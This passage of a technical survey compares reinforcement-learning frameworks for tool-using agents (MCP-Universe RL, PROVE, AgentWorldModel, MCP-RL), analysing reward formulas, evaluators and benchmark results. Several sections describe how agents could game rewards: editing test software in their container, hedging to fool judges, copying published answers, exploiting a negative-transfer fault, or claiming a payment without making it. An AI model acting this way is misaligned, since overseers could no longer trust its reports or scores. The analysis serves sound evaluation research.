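The three runs show that one framework can train agents with very different tools. The paper's statement that only the task specification changed is slightly too strong, because the harness, turn limit and container software also differed between domains. But these are settings, and the training loop stayed the same.

The size of the agents' improvement is less certain. The success rates come from the training tasks, and Salesforce says it did not aim for the best result on any benchmark. The agent probably did not achieve its bug-fixing result by memorising individual bugs. Sixty steps of 16 tasks cover at most 960 of the 4,574 tasks, so if the trainer did not repeat tasks, it scored each one before the model had learned from it. But all the tasks come from the same ten repositories, so the agent may have learned habits that work only there.

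The gain on applications, from 0.48 to 0.55, could be mostly chance. Even if the model stayed the same, its success rate would vary with the tasks in each batch. At a true rate of 0.5, the standard error for a batch is about 0.04 if all 128 attempts are independent, and 0.125 if the eight attempts at each task always succeed or fail together. A difference of 0.07 is weak evidence of improvement unless both figures are averages over many batches. The success rate also peaked near 0.7 before ending at 0.55, a drop larger than the reported gain.

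Each evaluator can also make mistakes, and training may teach the model to exploit them. The bug-fixing tests run in the container that the agent has edited, so a change to the test software could make a faulty repair pass. *MCP-Universe RL* does not report a check for this. The database queries in the application tasks can give a false result when the application has a fault. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who made the applications, compared program checks alone with a language-model judge that also saw the results of those checks in *Agent World Model*. Their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 55.66 on a separate tool-use benchmark after training with program checks alone and 64.50 after training with the judge and the checks together.

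In web research, the reward depends entirely on a language model's judgement. Luo and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the new framework, rejected such judges for their benchmark because a judge's knowledge goes out of date and its verdict can depend on style or invented facts. Giving the judge a reference answer reduces the first problem, since it need not know which river flows through Nuneaton. But an agent might still learn to hedge with answers like "the Anker or possibly the Avon" if the judge accepted them. The agent could also have found the reference answers online, because Lu and colleagues published their dataset and Salesforce does not mention blocking it. Part of the rise from 0.22 to 0.52 could therefore come from something other than better research.

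Tests on separate tasks would help settle these questions, and other groups have run such tests on models trained with the same data. Cao and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from other repositories. Its success rate rose from 24.4% to 39.4%. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,315 of their application tasks, and its success rate on part of Salesforce's own MCP-Universe benchmark rose from 6.70% to 11.17%. Both results show that skills learned from these tasks can transfer, but the models and training methods differed from Salesforce's. Salesforce has not published a similar test of its three trained agents.

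## PROVE: simulated services with rewards computed by program

IBM Research's *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, June 2026) presents PROVE (Programmatic Rewards On Verified Environments). Many episodes in PROVE share the same server programs, whereas Salesforce gave each attempt its own environment. Salesforce also used a language model to score web research, while PROVE computes every reward with a fixed formula. The formula compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list of calls that a larger model made for the same task.

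### Twenty servers that execute calls

PROVE has 20 MCP servers with 343 tools in total. Each server covers one service, such as a bank, an email account, a shop or a car, and offers between 10 and 40 tools. Abdelaziz and colleagues call these environments "live", meaning that a server executes each call and changes its own simulated data. If an agent transfers 50 euros, the simulated balance falls by 50 euros, and a later transfer can fail for lack of money.

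The server keeps separate data for each episode under its own session identifier. IBM trained with GRPO on batches of 16 tasks with 16 attempts each, so every round of updates needed 256 episodes. Salesforce's method for application tasks would need 256 containers for such a batch, whereas PROVE needs 256 sets of data inside a few server programs. The training software assigns the identifiers, so the scheme doesn't have to depend on the protocol-level sessions that MCP dropped in July 2026.

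This kind of isolation depends on the servers' code being correct. It would fail if a programmer stored the bank's balance in a variable that all sessions share, whereas separate containers would keep the sessions isolated despite that mistake.

### Executed and cached responses

Many developers avoid running tools during training because real calls can take seconds, cost money and have side effects. Instead, they collect responses in advance and return them to the agent from a cache. This works for calls already in the cache, but in reinforcement learning the agent also has to try new ones.

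*Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cache of more than 100,000 responses from the travel site Booking.com. An agent that makes a call outside the cache gets an error such as "No results found", even if the call was sensible. *CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) returns the closest stored response instead. About half of its model's calls matched a stored call exactly. Another 17% got the response to a similar call, and 33% got any response from the same tool. An agent that correctly asked for the weather in Lisbon could therefore receive the weather in Tokyo. To avoid punishing the agent for this, *CacheRL* lowers the weight of the final answer in the reward from 0.6 to as little as 0.1 when the matches are poor. The reward then depends mostly on the form of the attempt, such as whether the tool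 names were valid.

A cache can also return outdated results. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file, changes it and reads it again. A cache that matches calls only by tool name and arguments returns the old text the second time. PROVE's servers avoid this because they run every call on the current data.

TVCACHE avoids it too, with a stricter cache that reuses a response only if an earlier attempt made exactly the same sequence of calls since the start of the episode. Otherwise, it runs the tool. In tests on three kinds of task, up to 70% of calls hit the cache, and the median tool call became up to 6.9 times as fast, with no loss of reward in training. TVCACHE still needs a working environment for new sequences, so it could speed up servers like PROVE's but not replace them.

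Abdelaziz and colleagues count it as an advantage that a new domain requires only a new executable server, with no responses to collect. However, someone has to write that server, and the agent learns how the program behaves, which may differ from how a real bank behaves. This difference is less of a concern with Cheng and colleagues' responses, which came from a real service.

### From a list of tools to 13,517 examples

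Each training example needs a request and a reference. IBM generated most of the examples with a pipeline that uses the same servers as training does.

The pipeline first looks for dependencies between tools. A language model classifies each pair of tools on a server by whether one needs the other's output, one must run first to create the right state, or neither. In the shop, whose 23 tools form 253 pairs, adding a product to the cart might need an identifier from a search, and checking out might need a cart with something in it. The pipeline joins these dependencies into chains of two to five tools.

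The pipeline then samples existing entities by running the server's search and list tools, and keeps those with enough data, such as accounts with money in them. It gives their names and identifiers to the model that writes the request. Without them, the model might mention an account or a product that the server doesn't have, and the calls based on that request would fail.

A teacher model, Gemma-4-31B-it, generates the conversation, and the server executes each call as the teacher makes it. If a call fails, the teacher can correct the arguments, try another tool or explain why it is giving up. To vary the difficulty, the pipeline leaves information out of 40% of the requests, adds three to eight irrelevant tools in 40% of cases, and removes the lists of permitted values from the tools' schemas in 30%.

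Finally, the pipeline resets the server, replays the conversation and discards it if more than 30% of the calls cause errors. It also removes conversations whose calls closely resemble those of another. A conversation with three failed calls out of ten would still pass, and a search that finds nothing doesn't count as an error, so some references may contain useless calls. An agent could earn credit for repeating them.

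The final set has four parts:

| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Conversations on the 20 servers | 10,895 |
| Conversations in which a needed tool is missing and the agent should ask for clarification | 1,500 |
| Requests that need no tool, from the dataset When2Call | 806 |
| Requests that no available tool can meet, from xLAM-Irrelevance | 316 |
| Total | 13,517 |

### The five parts of the reward

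Suppose a customer asks for one blue kettle and wants to use a coupon. The reference could contain four calls, each of which depends on the one before:

```python
search_products(query="blue kettle")        # returns K-7
add_to_cart(product_id="K-7", quantity=1)
apply_coupon(code="SPRING")
checkout(address="home")
```

PROVE scores an attempt with a weighted sum of five parts:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{validity}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{coverage}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{efficiency}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{name}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{arg}}$$

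**Validity** is the average score of the agent's calls. A call earns one third for naming an available tool, one third for including the required arguments with the right types, and one third for running without an error. If the agent writes the quantity as the word "one" instead of the number 1, the call gets 1/3. If it applies an expired coupon, the call gets 2/3, because the call is well formed but the server rejects it. Validity can't be the whole reward, since an agent could get the full score by making one successful search and stopping.

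**Coverage** measures how much of the reference the agent completed in the right order:

$$R_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} m(g) \prod_{(j,g) \in E} \mathbf{1}[\mu(j) < \mu(g)]$$

*G* is the set of reference steps, and $m(g)$ is 1 if the agent made a call that matches step *g* and 0 otherwise. *E* contains the dependencies, and $\mu$ gives the position of each matching call in the attempt. The product is 1 only if every step *g* depends on came earlier. A match requires the right tool and argument names, but the values can differ. If the agent checks out before it applies the coupon, the checkout gets no credit and coverage falls to 3/4. The coupon call would probably fail because the cart is now empty, which would lower validity to (1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.92.

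Coverage is a form of recall that measures only how many reference steps appear in the attempt. An agent that doesn't know which of two tools is right can call both without lowering coverage or validity, as long as both calls succeed. A reward with only these two parts would therefore encourage unnecessary calls.

**Efficiency** is a penalty for calls beyond a budget *B*:

$$R_{\text{efficiency}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil \beta\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil$$

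Here $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of reference calls, $\beta$ sets the slack and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. IBM used 0.5 for both. The kettle task has four reference calls, so its budget is 4 + 2 = 6. An agent that makes nine calls is three over and gets −α × 3/6 = −0.25, which takes 0.0375 off the total after weighting. Leaving out the checkout would lose 0.125 in coverage, the same as making ten calls over the budget.

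Even a penalty this small can affect training. If the attempts in a group differ only in this part of the reward, the penalty's weight does not affect their GRPO advantages.

**Tool names** are scored by the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference. In a four-call task, two extra calls to tools outside the reference lower this score from 4/4 to 4/6, which lowers the reward by 0.067. Abdelaziz and colleagues write that such a task allows two extra calls before any penalty applies, but this is true only of the efficiency part. In a nine-call attempt with five calls to tools outside the reference, the lower name score reduces the reward by 0.111, about three times as much as the efficiency penalty.

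The **argument values** part adds a bonus for filling in the same values as the reference, averaged over the matched calls. When a request needs no tool, PROVE ignores all five parts and gives 1 if the agent makes no call and 0 otherwise.

Under these rules, five attempts at the kettle task would score as follows:

| Attempt | Validity | Coverage | Efficiency | Names | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
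| The four reference calls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.30 |
| The same four and five calls to other tools | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.44 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Checkout before the coupon | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Ten kettles instead of one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.29 |
| The right purchase, with the kettle found by browsing a category | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 |

### Correct solutions that differ from the reference

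The agent that buys ten kettles scores 1.29, while the one that buys the right kettle by another route scores only 1.00. The second agent skips the search call, and under the rule PROVE adopts from Cheng and colleagues, a missing step also cancels the credit for the step that depends on it. If these two attempts were in the same group, GRPO would favour the wrong purchase.

PROVE accepts independent steps in any order, and validity does not depend on the reference. But PROVE gives no coverage credit for a different tool that does the same job. Although a program computes the reward, much of the reward measures agreement with Gemma's choice of tools. The dependencies also come from a language model, so if it wrongly labels one tool as a prerequisite for another, correct attempts that use them in the opposite order lose credit.

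Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TIER* that rewards based on a reference fail for this reason on long tasks. Their own reward checks the form of the calls, whether they run and whether the final answer is correct, and it gives half of the points for the answer. They trained Qwen3-8B with different rewards and tested it on questions that required up to six calls. On questions with five or six calls, the model trained with their reward answered 90% correctly, while the model trained to match a reference answered none correctly.

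This result is better evidence for their reward than for their explanation. A third model, trained only on the format and the final answer, also scored 0% on those questions, although its reward accepted any correct route. Matching a reference therefore can't be the only cause of failure. Kulkarni and colleagues also wrote the test themselves, and each of its questions has an answer that a program can check. The request for a kettle has no such answer, because what matters is the order in the shop's database.

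A program could check that order directly. The evaluators in *MCP-Universe RL* already inspect the environment after the episode for some tasks. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues point out in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* that such checks usually need a fully deterministic service, which is expensive to build. IBM has already built services that reset to the same state, so IBM could run the reference, record the resulting orders and compare them with the agent's. This comparison would give the ten kettles a low score and accept the other route.

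A reward based only on the final state would often give a weak model nothing to learn from. Scale Labs, which trained a model on similar tasks, found that more than 85% of attempts did not fully solve the task and would have earned nothing under such a reward. It also warns that scoring only the steps encourages a model to perform them without solving the task. Combining partial credit for valid calls with a larger reward for the right final state would address both problems, but Abdelaziz and colleagues did not test this.

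### Results for four models

IBM trained four models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for 350 steps and tested them on three benchmarks. BFCL Multi-Turn tests function calling over several turns, including cases where a tool or a parameter is missing. In τ²-bench, the agent helps simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. T-Eval tests six separate skills, such as planning and reviewing.

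| Model | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 to 29.0 (+10.2) | 25.0 to 28.6 (+3.6) | 76.7 to 78.2 (+1.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 to 26.9 (+0.9) | 25.8 to 29.3 (+3.5) | 78.8 to 80.7 (+1.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 to 16.8 (+3.7) | 15.0 to 21.8 (+6.8) | 66.9 to 73.4 (+6.5) |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 to 33.5 (+0.1) | 24.9 to 31.3 (+6.4) | 73.5 to 77.9 (+4.4) |

All twelve scores rose, but the gains of 0.1 and 0.9 points on BFCL are too small to count as improvements. Each category score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests 200 tasks per category and 800 in total. At that size, a score near 27% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Granite's 0.1-point gain combines a gain of 6.5 points on tasks with a missing function, a situation that the training data included, with losses of 1.5 to 2.5 points in each of the other three categories.

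IBM trained Qwen3-8B at a twentieth of Qwen3-4B's learning rate because the larger model became unstable at the higher rate, and its training reward hardly changed. Yet its τ²-bench score rose by 3.5 points, almost as much as Qwen3-4B's. Either small changes in the weights had effects that the training reward did not measure, or differences of this size can arise by chance.

### What the ablations can show

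IBM measured what each part of the reward contributes by retraining Qwen3-4B without that part. In another run, IBM kept the efficiency penalty but set the slack to zero.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
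| Efficiency with no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |

Removing the efficiency penalty lowered the total score across the three benchmarks by just under six points. Abdelaziz and colleagues put this drop at about nine points, but that figure comes from the run with no slack in the budget. A strict budget therefore did more harm than no budget, which makes sense if some tasks require the agent to look around before it acts.

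Another experiment casts doubt on how much these differences mean. IBM generated the training data again with a different teacher, Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-4B scored 22.6 on BFCL instead of 29.0. Abdelaziz and colleagues describe the results for the two teachers as within noise, but the 6.4-point gap is about as large as the biggest drop in the ablations, and they report neither repeated runs nor error bars. If chance can produce a gap that large, it could also explain the ablation results. Otherwise, the choice of teacher matters, as one would expect when the teacher's calls serve as the reference.

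The results are more consistent against supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the example conversations. When IBM trained models on the same data with both methods, PROVE scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, the exception being Qwen2.5-7B on BFCL, where imitation reached 22.5 and PROVE 16.8. On τ²-bench, imitation left three of the four models worse than before training, and Qwen3-8B fell from 25.8 to 11.5. The two methods did not use the data equally, since fine-tuning went through all the examples three times, while PROVE's 350 steps of 16 tasks cover at most 5,600 of them. Still, PROVE's models did better on a benchmark with different tools and tasks, even though their reward also favoured the teacher's solutions.

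## AgentWorldModel and MCP-RL: environments and tasks written by language models

PROVE has twenty servers, and each further domain would need another program. AgentWorldModel, which Wang and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and Snowflake published in February 2026, automates this work by using GPT-5 to write whole applications, including their databases, tools, tasks and checks. MCP-RL, which OpenPipe released in 2025, starts from an existing MCP server and uses language models only to write the tasks and score the attempts.

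### From a name to a working application

AgentWorldModel builds each application in five stages:

1. Starting from 100 popular websites, GPT-5 proposes and describes further applications. A filter removes sites that mainly offer reading matter, such as news, and keeps those where users create, change and delete records.
2. GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each application. Tools alone must be enough to complete them, and the user has already logged in.
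3. It designs a database that covers the tasks and fills it with suitable data. A task about returning a kettle, for example, needs an order that contains one.
4. It designs the tools, then writes a Python program, on average about 2,000 lines long, that offers them over MCP.
5. For each task, it writes a function that compares the database before and after an attempt.

AgentWorldModel generates the tasks first, then uses GPT-5 to create data that fits them. PROVE's pipeline, by contrast, had to search its servers for existing accounts and products before it could write a sensible request.

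The pipeline also runs what GPT-5 has written and returns any error message to the model for correction, up to five times. More than 85% of the databases, data sets and programs worked on the first attempt. The pipeline allows errors in up to 10% of a database's tables or data, but the server has to start and return its tool list. These tests can miss a program that runs without crashing but does the wrong thing.

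The pipeline produced 1,000 applications with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. Wang and colleagues put the cost at $57.09 per 100 samples, or about $570 for the whole collection if a sample means one application. Snowflake released the pipeline, environments and trained models, and Wang and colleagues also offer the collection through OpenEnv.

### A music service with 45 tools

One application imitates Spotify. It has 45 tools and about 2,400 lines of code, and it stores playlists, tracks and listening history but no sound. In one task, the agent has to find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and add it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". In simplified form, the function that checks the result works like this:

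```python
before = playlist_tracks(initial_db, "Driving Vibes")
after = playlist_tracks(final_db, "Driving Vibes")
song = find_track(final_db, "Blinding Lights", "The Weeknd")
return {
    "tracks_before": len(before),
    "tracks_after": len(after),
    "new_tracks": after - before,
    "song_added": song in after and song not in before,
}
```

A judge, also GPT-5, receives this output and the agent's trajectory and chooses one of four verdicts. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed task, and 0 for an agent error or an environment error. A badly formed tool call immediately ends the episode with a reward of −1.

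The judge makes the final decision because the function can be wrong. In this example, `find_track` returns only one recording. If the database contained both a single and an album version, an agent could reasonably add the version that `find_track` didn't return and still get `song_added: False`. The judge could correct this by reading the title in `new_tracks`.

The function also checks only one playlist. If the agent deleted all the user's other playlists, its output would be the same. The deletions would appear only in the trajectory, where the judge would have to detect them.

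### Results outside the synthetic applications

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on 3,315 tasks across 526 of the applications. Each training step had 64 tasks with 16 attempts each, so it needed 1,024 running servers. Every server had its own copy of the application's database, which the trainer restored after the episode. Salesforce later used the same number of tasks for its application agent.

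None of the three test benchmarks used the synthetic applications:

| Model | BFCL v3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.92 to 64.50 | 15.83 to 22.57 | 6.15 to 6.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.83 to 65.94 | 26.44 to 33.45 | 6.70 to 11.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.25 to 70.18 | 36.69 to 39.03 | 8.38 to 12.29 |

All nine scores rose, but some of the gains are small. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a set of 179 tasks. On a set that size, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 20 tasks instead of 12, and the smallest model solved 12 instead of 11.

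On BFCL, most of the improvement came from single-turn requests. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores in the two single-turn categories rose by about 21 and 14 points, while its multi-turn score rose only from 43.88 to 45.00. The overall score is the average of these three categories. It excludes a fourth category, which tests whether a model avoids calling tools that don't fit the request. The model's score in that category fell from 76.42 to 70.80. Wang and colleagues think their format rule probably caused this drop, because it encourages tool use and penalises refusals.

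Some of the gain may also come from practice with an unusual format. In training, the agent had only two tools, `list_tools` and `call_tool`, and used them to reach each application's tools instead of seeing those tools as separate functions. Wang and colleagues used the same format in the tests, where the untrained models had not practiced it. But practice can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on only 10 applications would have learned the format too, yet its scores fell sharply. Scores rose with 100 applications and again with 526.

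How the trainer handled long conversations mattered at least as much for the smallest model. Wang and colleagues normally showed the model only the task, the tool list and the three most recent turns, and trained it on the same shortened history. When they trained and tested it on full histories, it scored 55.35 on BFCL, 15.92 on τ²-bench and 6.15 on MCP-Universe. These scores are almost identical to the untrained model's, although the training applications had not changed.

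Two other comparisons help separate the effect of the applications from that of reinforcement learning in general. In the first, GPT-5 simulated the tools' responses in place of executable code. The 8-billion-parameter model trained this way improved to 31.30 on τ²-bench, but scored slightly below the untrained model on BFCL (52.53) and MCP-Universe (6.15). The second used EnvScaler, a set of 191 generated environments. Models trained on it did better on τ²-bench, where the 8-billion-parameter model reached 39.39, but that model fell to 36.83 on BFCL. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench, but they did not test this.

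### Faults in the generated code

Wang and colleagues had two language models look for faults in 100 of the applications. GPT-5.1 found at least one in 74% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83%. Most faults affected only a few tools or unusual inputs. GPT-5.1 judged that a fault made 14.0% of the tasks impossible to complete, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 11.5% were. The corresponding figures for EnvScaler were 57.1% and 46.8%.

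A manual inspection found that 44% of the faults came from inputs the code did not handle, such as missing or out-of-range values. The instructions to GPT-5 may have contributed, because they prohibited error handling and any validation beyond data types, apparently to keep the programs simple enough to run.

Impossible tasks waste computing time and make a collection look harder than it is. Each of the three models failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of its training tasks. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but if the estimates of impossible tasks are right, around half of the unsolved tasks could be impossible.

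About 4% of training attempts ended in an environment error. If these errors were independent, 48% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one, but they probably cluster, since most resulted from particular actions by the agent. An attempt that ends in an error gets 0, the same as a failed attempt. This is the same problem as with the timeouts in Paniego's painting environment.

A fault that makes a task easier is worse for training than one that blocks it. Suppose a generated banking environment accepts any integer as the amount of a transfer. A transfer of −5,000 cents would take 50 euros from the recipient and add them to the sender's account. If the task were to raise the balance to a certain level, the result would pass a check that queries the database, and GRPO would make negative transfers more likely. The agent would only have to try such a transfer once and get a high reward,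 even if it didn't understand that it was exploiting a fault. Wang and colleagues counted the faults but did not measure how often their agents came to rely on one.

The applications also leave out situations that matter in real services. Every task assumes a logged-in user, so the agent never has to learn which records it may open, and the tool results contain no deliberately malicious text. Wang and colleagues say developers should train agents in access control and test how they handle malicious input before using them in production.

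### MCP-RL: tasks from a tool list

OpenPipe's *MCP•RL* uses an existing server, which avoids the faults found in generated applications. The training program requests the server's tool list and passes it to a language model, which writes tasks of varying difficulty. In the sample code, this model writes 100 tasks, the agent attempts each one four times, and a judge model scores the attempts. The developer doesn't have to supply example solutions or write a scoring program.

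A tool list describes what a server can do but not what data it holds. That is enough to write tasks for a weather service, where a model can ask for the forecast in Denver without seeing the data. For a bank, the model might invent an account number, and every attempt at the task would fail.

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many generated tasks are unsuitable. The team at Microsoft Research had a model write more than 1,000 tasks for 28 MCP servers and used automated judges to keep those that seemed solvable and useful. It then ran a large model on these tasks and kept only the 304 on which the model scored at least 4 out of 10. Some of the rejected tasks were impossible with the available tools, and some were too hard for the small models the team wanted to train.

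An existing server may also have no way to reset its state, and OpenPipe's sample loop does not include a reset. OpenPipe suggests using MCP-RL with databases and file systems, but the four attempts at a task could then change the same data.

The demonstration avoids this problem because its agents only read forecasts, so they can't interfere with one another. It is a notebook that trains a model with 3 billion parameters on a server for the US National Weather Service, according to OpenPipe's *Agent Reinforcement Trainer*, the description of the library that contains MCP-RL. OpenPipe lists a performance comparison for the notebook as "coming soon". MCP-RL is therefore usable software, but there is no controlled study of how much it improves an agent.

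### How a ranking becomes a reward

The judge in MCP-RL scores all the attempts at a task together, giving each a number from 0 to 1 that GRPO uses as a reward. OpenPipe's *RULER*, the guide to this method, argues that a language model can compare several attempts more easily than it can score one alone.

In OpenPipe's example, three attempts at telling a joke about computers get scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation about 0.327, so the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the judge gave 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the advantages would be the same. The judge therefore doesn't need a consistent standard from one task to the next.

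The distances between the scores also matter, so OpenPipe's further claim that only the relative rankings matter is not quite true. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the order is unchanged, but the advantages become +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40. The trainer now reinforces the middle joke, which it would have neither reinforced nor discouraged before.

Relative scores can help on hard tasks, because a judge can still score the closest attempt highest when every attempt fails. But GRPO also magnifies small differences between scores. If four failed attempts get 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as if the scores had been 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The difference between 0.15 and 0.05 may reflect real progress or only a more polite answer, but the advantages are the same either way. GRPO also magnifies small differences when all four attempts are correct.

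OpenPipe reports that models trained with this judge slightly outperformed those trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. It recommends groups of four to eight because a judge's scoring can become less reliable with very large groups. If the judge fails to respond, the recommended setting drops the whole group instead of recording false zeros.

### Rubrics and the Scale experiment

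Another way to make a judge more consistent is to give it a rubric, a list of separate requirements for the task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a judge that gives one overall score may be strict with one attempt and lenient with the next, which adds noise to the comparison that GRPO makes. They had GPT-5 write a rubric once for each task and used it for every attempt. The judge scores each requirement *i* between 0 and 1, and the reward is

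$$R = \sum_{c} \alpha_c \, \frac{\sum_{i \in c} W_i\, d_i}{\sum_{i \in c} W_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the judge's score, $W_i$ is the requirement's weight, and $\alpha_c$ is the weight of category *c*. The four categories cover completing the task, choosing suitable tools, using correct parameters and basing the answer on the tools' results. Because each category has its own fixed weight, ten requirements about parameters can't outweigh the task itself. Gupta and colleagues report that an open model with 30 billion parameters, guided by these rubrics, gave a better training signal than GPT-4o did with a general instruction to judge the attempt.

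Scale Labs tested rubric rewards on a larger set of tasks. Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 samples, each with a prompt and a rubric. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each rubric item as passed or failed, and the reward was the fraction of essential items passed. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require several MCP tools, the results were:

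| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of rubric items | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks that reached a score of 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks that reached a score of 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The pass rate at the higher threshold more than doubled, but about 83% of tasks still fell short of it. Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish within the turn limit. The untrained model often reached the limit without submitting an answer, whereas the trained model usually finished. A model that submits nothing fails every item about its final answer, so finishing would raise the score even if the model's research were no better.

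The experiment also can't show how much the rubrics contributed, because Dumitru and colleagues did not train a second model with a different reward. They say that shortening tool outputs and limiting the number of turns had a significant effect. They built the training set to improve performance on MCP Atlas, so the result is weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks than Wang and colleagues' tests are.

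A published example shows how partial credit works. The agent had to compare the number of billing complaints in two months, find out when a particular employee last logged in, and calculate customers' average feedback. It searched the complaints correctly, but then examined the wrong one and looked for the feedback in a tool for share prices. Dumitru and colleagues show seven of the 47 items in the task's rubric. The agent passed the two about choosing and using the search tool and failed the five about facts and answers. If these were the only items and all were essential, it would earn 2/7, or 0.29, without answering anything correctly.

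Some items may also penalise a good method. One requires the agent to identify that customer 34 gave a rating of 5, and another requires it to give the average rating, 4.95. An agent that had the database calculate the average would pass the second item but could fail the first.

### What database checks and judges miss

A database check compares the states before and after an attempt, but not the steps between them. If an agent opened every customer's medical record before finding the right one, the database would be unchanged. If it sent 50 euros to a stranger, got them back and then paid the landlord, the final balances would look correct. A check can also reject a successful attempt. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent tried to create a routine, but the tool returned an error and the database didn't change. The code alone would have recorded a failure. The judge accepted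 the attempt because the trajectory indicated that repeating the action had no further effect.

A judge without access to the database can make the opposite mistake. In another example, an error in a tool call misled an agent into duplicating an event and adding a session to the copy. Those calls succeeded, so a judge that saw only the trajectory could have accepted the result. The database check showed that the original event had not changed.

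The risk is greater if the judge sees only the agent's final answer. An agent could then write "I have sent the 50 euros" without calling the payment tool, and training would reward it for the claim. OpenPipe's documentation is inconsistent about what the judge sees. According to the guide to the judge, it receives whole trajectories, but according to the MCP-RL page, the judge can work purely from the final output. Developers who train agents to change records would need to ensure the judge also sees the tool calls and their results.

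Wang and colleagues trained each model with three kinds of evaluator. For the 8-billion model, the scores were:

| Evaluator | BFCL v3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| Judge alone | 55.46 | 26.44 | 10.62 |
| Database check and answer check | 60.00 | 29.59 | 5.59 |
| Judge with the results of the database check | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

The combination was best on every benchmark for this model. Wang and colleagues describe the judge alone as the weakest option, but it did much better than the program checks on MCP-Universe. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the judge alone beat the program checks on all three benchmarks. Both lowered that model's τ²-bench score, from 36.69 before training to 31.03 with the judge alone and 29.50 with the program checks.

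To measure the combined evaluator's reliability, Wang and colleagues had three models judge each of 100 trajectories five times. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict at least once on 9.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18.0% and an open Qwen model on 23.7%. The study has no human verdicts for comparison, so these figures measure only consistency. A judge that accepted a convincing false claim in a trajectory all five times would count as perfectly consistent on it. Neither OpenPipe nor Scale gives an error rate for its judge.

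## Multi-harness training: recording the model's tokens instead of standardising its tools

In the cases so far, the training software built the agent's prompts and ran its tool calls. Outside training, models often run in finished harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which have their own instructions, tools and ways of shortening long conversations. A developer could rebuild such a harness for training, but the copy might behave differently from the original. Alternatively, the developer can run the original and place a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the harness and the model. The proxy records what the model reads and writes, and the trainer uses the recording to update the model. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, published on Hugging Face, covers reinforcement learning for open models inside many real harnesses, including Claude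 Code and Codex.

*Agent Lightning* (2025) was an early framework that separated agents from the trainer. A server trained the model and made it available, while a client ran the agent and collected its trajectories without changes to the agent's code. The framework trained three agents, each built with a different development kit, to query databases, answer questions from retrieved documents and solve mathematics problems. As evidence, the paper reported that rewards rose steadily during training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) added a coding agent and a full account of its training, because existing frameworks rarely offered a complete, reproducible example.

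### One request through the proxy

OpenEnv has environments for two coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, that use a recording proxy. An episode in which the agent has to repair a failing test would run as follows:

1. The environment starts a sandbox and runs the task's setup commands, for example to fetch the code.
2. It starts the agent with the proxy's address in place of a model provider's.
3. The agent's harness combines its own instructions, its tool descriptions and the task into a prompt, and sends this to the proxy as text.
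4. The proxy adds a request for log probabilities and forwards the prompt to vLLM, an open-source program that runs the model. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token when it chose it.
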